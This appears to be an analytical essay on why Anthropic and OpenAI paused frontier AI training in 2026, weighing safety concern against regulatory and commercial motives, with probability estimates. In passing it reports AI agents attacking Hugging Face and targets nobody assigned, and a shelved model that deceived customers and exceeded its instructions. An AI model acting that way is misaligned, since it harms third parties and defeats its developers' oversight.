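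Outside researchers have measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI found a wider gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

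| Lead | Source of the figure | Size | Share used up by six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models over open-weight models, general benchmarks | Measured (Raschka) | About 3 months | 46% |
| Closed models over open-weight models, cybersecurity | Measured (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months | 20–23% |
| American developers over Chinese ones | Company statement (Amodei) | At most 6 to 12 months, usually | At least 12–23% |

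These shares assume that competitors keep working at full speed and that the delayed company makes up none of the time, but neither assumption quite holds. Anthropic expects to recover some of the six weeks, and OpenAI's two training halts also add up to about six weeks, though they interrupted different work. The measured gaps compare publicly available models, so they provide little information about the stronger models that developers have not released.

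The faster AI models improve, the more progress a developer gives up with each week of a pause. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, six weeks in late 2026 brought about as much progress as 12 weeks in late 2025.

#### Revenue and direct spending

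Delaying training costs a developer little revenue at first, because customers keep paying for existing models. Anthropic released new Claude models in September, October and November, the last of them three weeks before it announced the delay. The developer loses revenue later if its next model reaches customers late or competitors win them over in the meantime.

OpenAI wrote that its security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research," but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the cost of the pause.

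As a hypothetical example, if a new model would add $50 million a week to a developer's profit, and a six-week delay in training makes it four weeks late, the developer loses $200 million. If the developer has $10 billion at stake in a rule, its expected gain would equal the $200 million loss if the delay moved the rule's probability two percentage points in its favor.

#### Share offerings

In early September both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Altman then said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work left and could do that work better as a private company. A postponed offering may still go ahead later, so the cost of the delay depends on how soon the company needs the money and what investors will pay by then.

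Anthropic went ahead with its offering, which raised $81 billion, the largest on record, and its shares began trading on November 19. Eleven days later, it announced the delay in pre-training. Its shares, which had slipped below the $83 offering price the week before, rose 15.9 percent that day to close at $106.45. The rise does not suggest that investors expected the delay to be expensive. But one day's price is weak evidence, especially for a newly listed company whose chief executive published a long essay on several subjects that morning.

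### The rules in prospect

When the August pauses began, most American rules on AI were state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but it does not limit how capable a model they may train. In June the White House and its allies in Congress had revived an effort to preempt state AI laws with a federal one. A new federal law could therefore have loosened the rules on developers as well as tightened them.

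By early September, days after Anthropic disclosed its summer pause, Congress was under more pressure to act. The most severe proposal was a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Berkowitz describes Sanders's aim as forcing a pause and making the most advanced AI illegal. Other legislators were asking the Speaker of the House to keep members in session to deal with AI before the November elections. The company heads made their statements on September 12, during this debate.

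President Trump opposed a slowdown. In late September, after agreeing with President Xi Jinping of China to share information on the dangers of AI, he told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes," a remark Condon reported together with OpenAI's second training halt. Trump's opposition made a federal law requiring a pause unlikely in the short term, because it would have needed his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

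On September 29, the day after news broke that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved, AI companies and Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei wrote that it advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had proposed. On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Reuters reported no requirement to pause.

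Anthropic announced its delay in pre-training after the elections, when control of Congress was about to change and, Lotz reports, calls for new restrictions on AI were growing. Amodei outlined a law that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had kept up, and argued that states should mostly be free to go further than any federal law. On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people.

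Trump will still be able to veto bills after the change in Congress. In January, Anthropic is due to decide whether to extend its delay, the new members of Congress take their seats, and the accord's minimum standards are due.

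## Which motive the AI pauses fit

In the economic models, restraint usually means a filter or a cleaner fuel, which adds to the cost of every unit a firm sells. A training pause doesn't raise the cost of serving existing customers, but it delays the developer. How much the delay hurts depends on what competitors do in the meantime, and a developer that is only a few weeks ahead could lose its lead.

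A company can also end a pause whenever it likes, though it cannot recover the lost weeks. This makes a pause a poor way to forestall a law, because Maxwell and colleagues found that nonbinding restraint has no effect on citizens who foresee its end. The company's freedom to resume matters less if it wants a law, because the pause then serves as a signal, and a signal only has to be expensive. Even after it ends, a pause can show legislators that a leading developer can stop training for six weeks and stay in business.

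Some competitors are also beyond the reach of American law. Suppose eight developers of equal size compete as in the Cournot model, five of them American and three Chinese. If a rule binds only the Americans, one of them gains only if the rule raises the other four's unit costs, on average, by more than twice as much as its own. If the rule binds all eight, the average increase for the other seven has to be only more than about 1.14 times its own. An American developer hoping to profit from regulation would therefore want the rules to cover Chinese models too, or some other policy to hold Chinese developers back.

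### The case for raising rivals' costs

Anthropic has asked for laws that would require its competitors to do what it already does or plans to do. In June, before the pauses, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory outside testing of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and a government power to block their release. In September he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. The firm in Denicolò's signaling model also adopts a standard early and then lobbies for it.

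A law that slowed every developer equally would tend to preserve their current ranking. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." If the law blocked capable models until their safeguards caught up, a company with a large safety staff could probably satisfy the regulator sooner than a challenger. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless the company's revenue keeps growing very fast.

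Other proposals would mainly burden competitors. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports three bills on chips and chip exports. Export limits would slow Chinese developers directly. Amodei also wants open-weight and closed models to face the same safety tests. He has argued that developers cannot revoke access to a model or update its safeguards once they have released its weights. Such developers would find it almost impossible to meet a rule requiring either. Forkast concludes that mandatory testing of all capable models would favor established companies.

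#### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and damaging startups (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack perplexing. He said the company had backed California's SB 53 only because Congress had not acted, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit everyone.

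The dispute intensified again in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at much lower cost. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it after first abstaining, but Anthropic did not sign. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition."

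Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He conceded that such a ban "would protect U.S. AI companies from competition" (Quartz, 2026) but denied ever having had that aim. His refusal to support the most lopsided proposal is some evidence against the accusation, but it is limited because strict testing could keep the most capable open models off the market without a formal ban.

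The accusers have interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that export controls would keep from Chinese customers. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture seem self-serving. They don't count a company's support for a law as capture if the law serves the public. Most of the experts they interviewed in early 2024 worried more about industry securing weak rules, or none, than excessive ones.

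### Who would bear the cost

California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported and which is now in force, is a useful test of Sacks's claim that Anthropic was using regulation to burden small companies. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that only well-funded developers reach. Its most demanding requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A startup below both thresholds has no compliance costs, so the law as written does not support Sacks's claim.

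A threshold can still protect the leaders, because a growing company will eventually cross it. A $10 million compliance bill would equal 2 percent of revenue for a company that had just reached $500 million, but only 0.02 percent for one with $50 billion. But a newcomer that pays only after it has succeeded is much less likely to stay out of the market than the one in the fixed-cost example, which had to pay from the start.

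SB 53 most clearly burdens Anthropic and its largest American competitors. Google and Meta can spread a fixed cost over far more revenue than a company that sells little besides AI. In a market of five similar developers, Anthropic would gain only if the law raised the others' unit costs by more than 1.25 times the increase in its own. Having to publish a framework and report incidents barely changes the cost of serving another customer, so it is hard to see how Anthropic would profit from SB 53 itself.

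A national pacing law combined with chip controls and tests for open-weight models is a better candidate than SB 53 for a law that would raise rivals' costs. It would reach the competitors that SB 53 hardly affects, and it could cost a cautious developer less than a careless one. But a law that reduced the danger would have the same effects, so they are evidence that Anthropic might gain from such a law but not that it paused in order to gain.

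### The case for forestalling

The pauses and the September calls for slower development came as demand for strict laws was growing. Shortly after those calls, *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article EconoTimes republished from The Conversation, suggested that a slowdown could delay legislation such as Senator Sanders's bill. The White House accord that followed was voluntary, and each signatory could tell legislators that the industry was already dealing with the problem. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that a modest program with broad participation is most likely to reassure people.

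The strongest evidence for this motive is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress and that Politico published on October 16. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

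Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was weaker in several ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

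Both bills would preempt state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that Anthropic's bill could forestall stronger regulation, though he says it has better provisions on company security, loss of containment and automated AI research.

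This resembles Philip Morris's strategy of supporting a mild federal law to keep out a harsher one. A private draft is also better evidence of what a company would accept than a public essay is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that Anthropic was offering these terms as late as September, the month Amodei publicly called for slower development.

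#### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic first stood by the draft, and a spokesperson told Politico that its proposals were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." Days later, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft partly translated Anthropic's policy framework into legislative language. He said the company would revise the section on preemption, and that the limits on the power to block a model were meant to guard against its abuse.

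Anthropic had a particular reason to fear such abuse. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, which led it to take models offline. After that, Anthropic might want a court to check the government's power even if it sincerely wanted dangerous models stopped. That would explain the high bar for blocking a model, but not why the draft let evaluators certify themselves.

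On December 7 Amodei said that his staff had written the text at the request of some congressional offices and gone beyond their task, and that he had never read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), adds that he considered the preemption language too broad and took responsibility for the mistakes. His account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's. Either Anthropic wanted Congress to pass something like the draft, or it let its staff give legislators terms that its chief executive had not checked.

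#### Amodei's support for binding law

In his November essay, Amodei asks for much more than was in the draft. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Companies would have to assess models used only internally. He thinks any federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" for the states, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

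The position on liability is the hardest to reconcile with forestalling regulation. Philip Morris threatened to kill a bill that did not limit the damages smokers could win, whereas, according to Cimino, even Anthropic's leaked draft preserved the states' common law on liability. The demand for a federal floor is weaker evidence against forestalling, because it came after an election had made broad preemption much harder to pass. A company also risks little by supporting a strict federal bill that the president is likely to veto.

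State lobbying is a better test because states can pass laws without Congress or the president. According to 凤凰网, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and had played a key part in passing the Illinois law. He also described drafting possible replacements for the structure of SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and calling the governor about it. This is his own account, but legislators in six states could contradict it.

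Although these actions together do not look like an attempt to avoid regulation, they could be an attempt to choose the rules, since state laws put pressure on Congress and other companies to accept a uniform federal law on terms Anthropic had helped to write. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, whose criticism prompted Amodei's December post, argued that Anthropic's leaders say sensible things about safety laws but that it was time to judge the company by its actions.

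### OpenAI's positions

OpenAI's record on legislation fits forestalling regulation better. It did not support SB 53 before the bill passed, and said afterward that it could "live with it." In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, required the findings to be published, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Weeks later OpenAI endorsed a version with none of these provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

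OpenAI has also asked for national rules. It endorsed the employees' letter in July and has called for a "coherent national framework" for evaluating models. But Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the essay Altman and Brockman published in November names no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. A firm that hoped to avoid a law would propose that companies set their own limits, though a sincere company that distrusted this government might propose the same.

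There is less evidence that OpenAI is trying to raise rivals' costs. It signed the letter defending open-weight models and has released one of its own. However, it has warned against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). A crackdown on that practice would hurt Chinese competitors and benefit both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has little to do with the two companies pausing their own training.

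#### Lobbying and political spending

Federal disclosures show that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.2 million. Meta spent $5.99 million, Google $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million. Anthropic's subjects included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, which match its public positions. OpenAI reported lobbying on copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. The disclosures don't show which side a company took, and these figures predate the pauses.

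Election spending is better evidence of where the companies stand on regulation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, reports that Brockman helped to form a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections, which pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies." Amodei says Anthropic has funded opposition to Leading the Future, the super PAC that Brockman backs. Brockman's political activity is not necessarily OpenAI's, but because he is its president, it makes OpenAI's general support for regulation less convincing.

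### Other explanations

#### Incidents and legal exposure

Recent incidents explain the summer and September training halts well. Each halt followed unauthorized actions by AI agents, and each time the company made resuming training conditional on better monitoring or security. A company using a pause mainly to impress legislators would have had less reason to fit the pause so closely to what had gone wrong.

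A company worried about legal liability would act in much the same way. If it knew that its agents had broken into other people's systems and kept training them in the same way, a plaintiff could use that against it in court. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that legal exposure was also growing in Europe, where strict liability for defective products would cover standalone software from December 9. A pause can both prevent harm and prepare a legal defense, and outsiders cannot tell from the pause alone which purpose mattered more.

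Both explanations fit Anthropic's November delay less well. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any particular incident, and it postponed work that had not yet begun.

#### Technical and financial convenience

The Conversation article also suggests that a pause could give overstretched companies time to recover their costs, or a respectable excuse for slower progress. The excuse explanation fits poorly with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up, and with OpenAI's release of a new frontier model within weeks of ending its second halt.

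Anthropic is also unlikely to have been short of cash, since it had just completed a record share offering. A shortage of computing power is more plausible, because a company that delays pre-training can use the same chips to serve paying customers. Outsiders do not know how Anthropic used those chips in November and December. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also has a simple commercial explanation, since customers do not want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions.

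Recruiting is another commercial reason for restraint. In November Amodei wrote that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Research on other industries found only limited support for labor-market explanations of restraint, but AI developers compete for a small number of very highly paid people, and many of their employees had signed the July letter.

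#### An agreement to slow down

Developers could also profit from slowing down together, even if they had no concern about safety and faced the same compliance costs. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion, and either can spend $1 billion to speed up its next model and take $2 billion of profit from the other. If only one speeds up, it earns $11 billion and the other earns $8 billion. If both speed up, the gains and losses cancel out and each earns $9 billion. Each developer earns more by speeding up, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if an agreement or a law stopped them from doing so.

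Antitrust law is suspicious of agreements among competitors to delay their products, because customers then wait longer for better ones. An AI developer may decide on its own to pause, and the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects developers that jointly ask Congress for a law, but a private agreement to pause is much riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding as a public safety measure, so a safety motive might not protect an agreement among AI developers. An agreement on common security standards that left each company free to train as fast as it liked would be easier to defend.

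Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Sacks replied that the companies could slow down whenever they chose and should stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel." The proposals do carry that danger, but the pauses do not fit his description. The two companies stopped different work at different times, and neither made its pause depend on the other's. In the example, a developer that holds back while its competitor speeds up earns $8 billion instead of $9 billion, so a cartel does not explain why either would pause alone.

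#### Sincere concern

Amodei gave two reasons in September for wanting slower progress. AI was speeding up the development of new AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted as a group against targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He had also worked on AI risks since 2016, long before Anthropic existed or could profit from regulation.

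Amodei's company has been less consistent. It weakened its commitment to halt development in February, and in August it played down the need for a pause shortly before disclosing one of its own. A six-week delay is also short given the danger he describes. He answers that stopping altogether would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he says but thinks his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions." Karpf's evidence is that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. OpenAI did better by that standard, since it postponed its offering and cited safety work, yet Karpf trusts Altman less than Amodei. He argues that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally, because whether readers see responsible leadership or salesmanship depends on whether they trust Amodei.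 He also thinks that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that good intentions are easily warped.

Amodei's theory makes the two motives difficult to separate, even for people inside the company. He believes that Anthropic can influence other developers to adopt safer practices, and that it has more influence when it leads the industry. An employee who accepts this can regard almost anything that helps Anthropic's business as good for safety. That employee could sincerely report acting out of concern and still favor the company in every decision, so even candid internal documents might not show which motive led to a pause.

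### The predictions applied to each company

The table applies each of the earlier predictions to the two companies. "Known" means that public evidence shows what the company did, not why.

| What to observe | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Position on binding law after the restraint | Known: supports it in the states and in Congress | Ambiguous: wants a national framework but names no means of enforcement |
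| Strictness of the law sought | Ambiguous: strict in Amodei's essays, weaker in the leaked draft | Known in one state: backed the weaker Massachusetts bill |
| Who would bear the law's cost | Ambiguous: all large developers, with extra burdens on open-weight and Chinese ones | Ambiguous: has published too little detail |
| Whether it asks peers to join voluntarily | Known: yes | Known: yes |
| Whether it shares safety methods | Ambiguous: publishes research, but competitors' use of it is hard to measure | Ambiguous: same |
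| Timing | Ambiguous: the summer pause followed incidents, the November delay an election | Known: both training halts followed incidents, though bills were also pending |
| What happens once the threat of a rule passes | Unobservable so far | Unobservable so far |
| Share prices on news that makes a rule likelier | Ambiguous: shares rose on November 30, amid other news | Unobservable: no traded shares |

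Anthropic's support for binding law counts against the motive of forestalling regulation, and its appeals to competitors to join count somewhat against raising rivals' costs. A sincere company would do both. But the evidence is ambiguous in the two rows that would best separate sincere concern from raising rivals' costs, which cover who pays and who can use the safety methods. OpenAI's timing fits a response to incidents, while its position in Massachusetts fits forestalling regulation.

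The cost of the pauses does not rule out a strategic motive for either company. If a company is worth around a trillion dollars, a law that changes its value by 1 percent changes it by about $10 billion. That equals the stake in the earlier hypothetical example, where a small change in the law's probability was enough to cover the cost of a delay.

### A judgment

The August and September training halts were most likely responses to incidents and to the legal and reputational risks they created. A probability of about 85 percent seems reasonable for both companies. OpenAI's approach to legislation looks most like an attempt to forestall regulation, with a probability of perhaps 60 percent, but its lobbying does not show that it halted training for the same reason.

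Anthropic's November delay is much harder to explain. The probabilities below are informed guesses about the main motive, meaning the one without which the company would have been least likely to delay. A reasonable person could put any of the larger probabilities 15 points higher or lower.

| Main motive for Anthropic's November delay | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sincere concern about safety | 45% |
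| Ordinary commercial reasons, including recruiting and computing power | 25% |
| Raising rivals' costs | 20% |
| Forestalling a stricter law | 10% |

The announcement was almost certainly meant in part to influence legislation, because Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as a demonstration of the principles he wanted in law. Either sincere concern or a wish to raise rivals' costs could explain that aim. Sincere concern is more likely, mainly because Anthropic has supported laws that burden itself and exempt small firms, and has accepted continued liability. Its probability remains below one half because of the leaked draft.

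#### What would change it in 2027

The first new evidence will come in January, when Anthropic decides whether to extend the delay. If Anthropic publishes what it had hoped to achieve and extends the delay because it has fallen short, sincere concern becomes a more likely motive. If it ends the delay on schedule without showing any progress on security or alignment, commercial convenience becomes more likely.

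The next federal draft that Anthropic gives legislators will be better evidence of its motives than another essay. If a revised draft still blocked stronger state laws, the probability that the company is trying to forestall regulation would rise well above 10 percent. Its reaction to amendments would help test whether it is trying to raise rivals' costs. If it kept supporting a pacing bill after Congress removed the chip controls and the rules on open-weight models, it would be hard to argue that it mainly wanted to burden competitors. Sacks's accusation would look much stronger if the company lost interest in the bill after those changes.

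The clearest change for OpenAI would be to support a specific bill with independent testing and penalties, and to lobby for its passage. Disclosures for the months after the pauses will show whether either company spent more on lobbying and on which subjects. If demand for regulation fades, or a veto rules out a federal law, observers can also see whether the evaluators keep their access and whether the companies still pause when their models misbehave.
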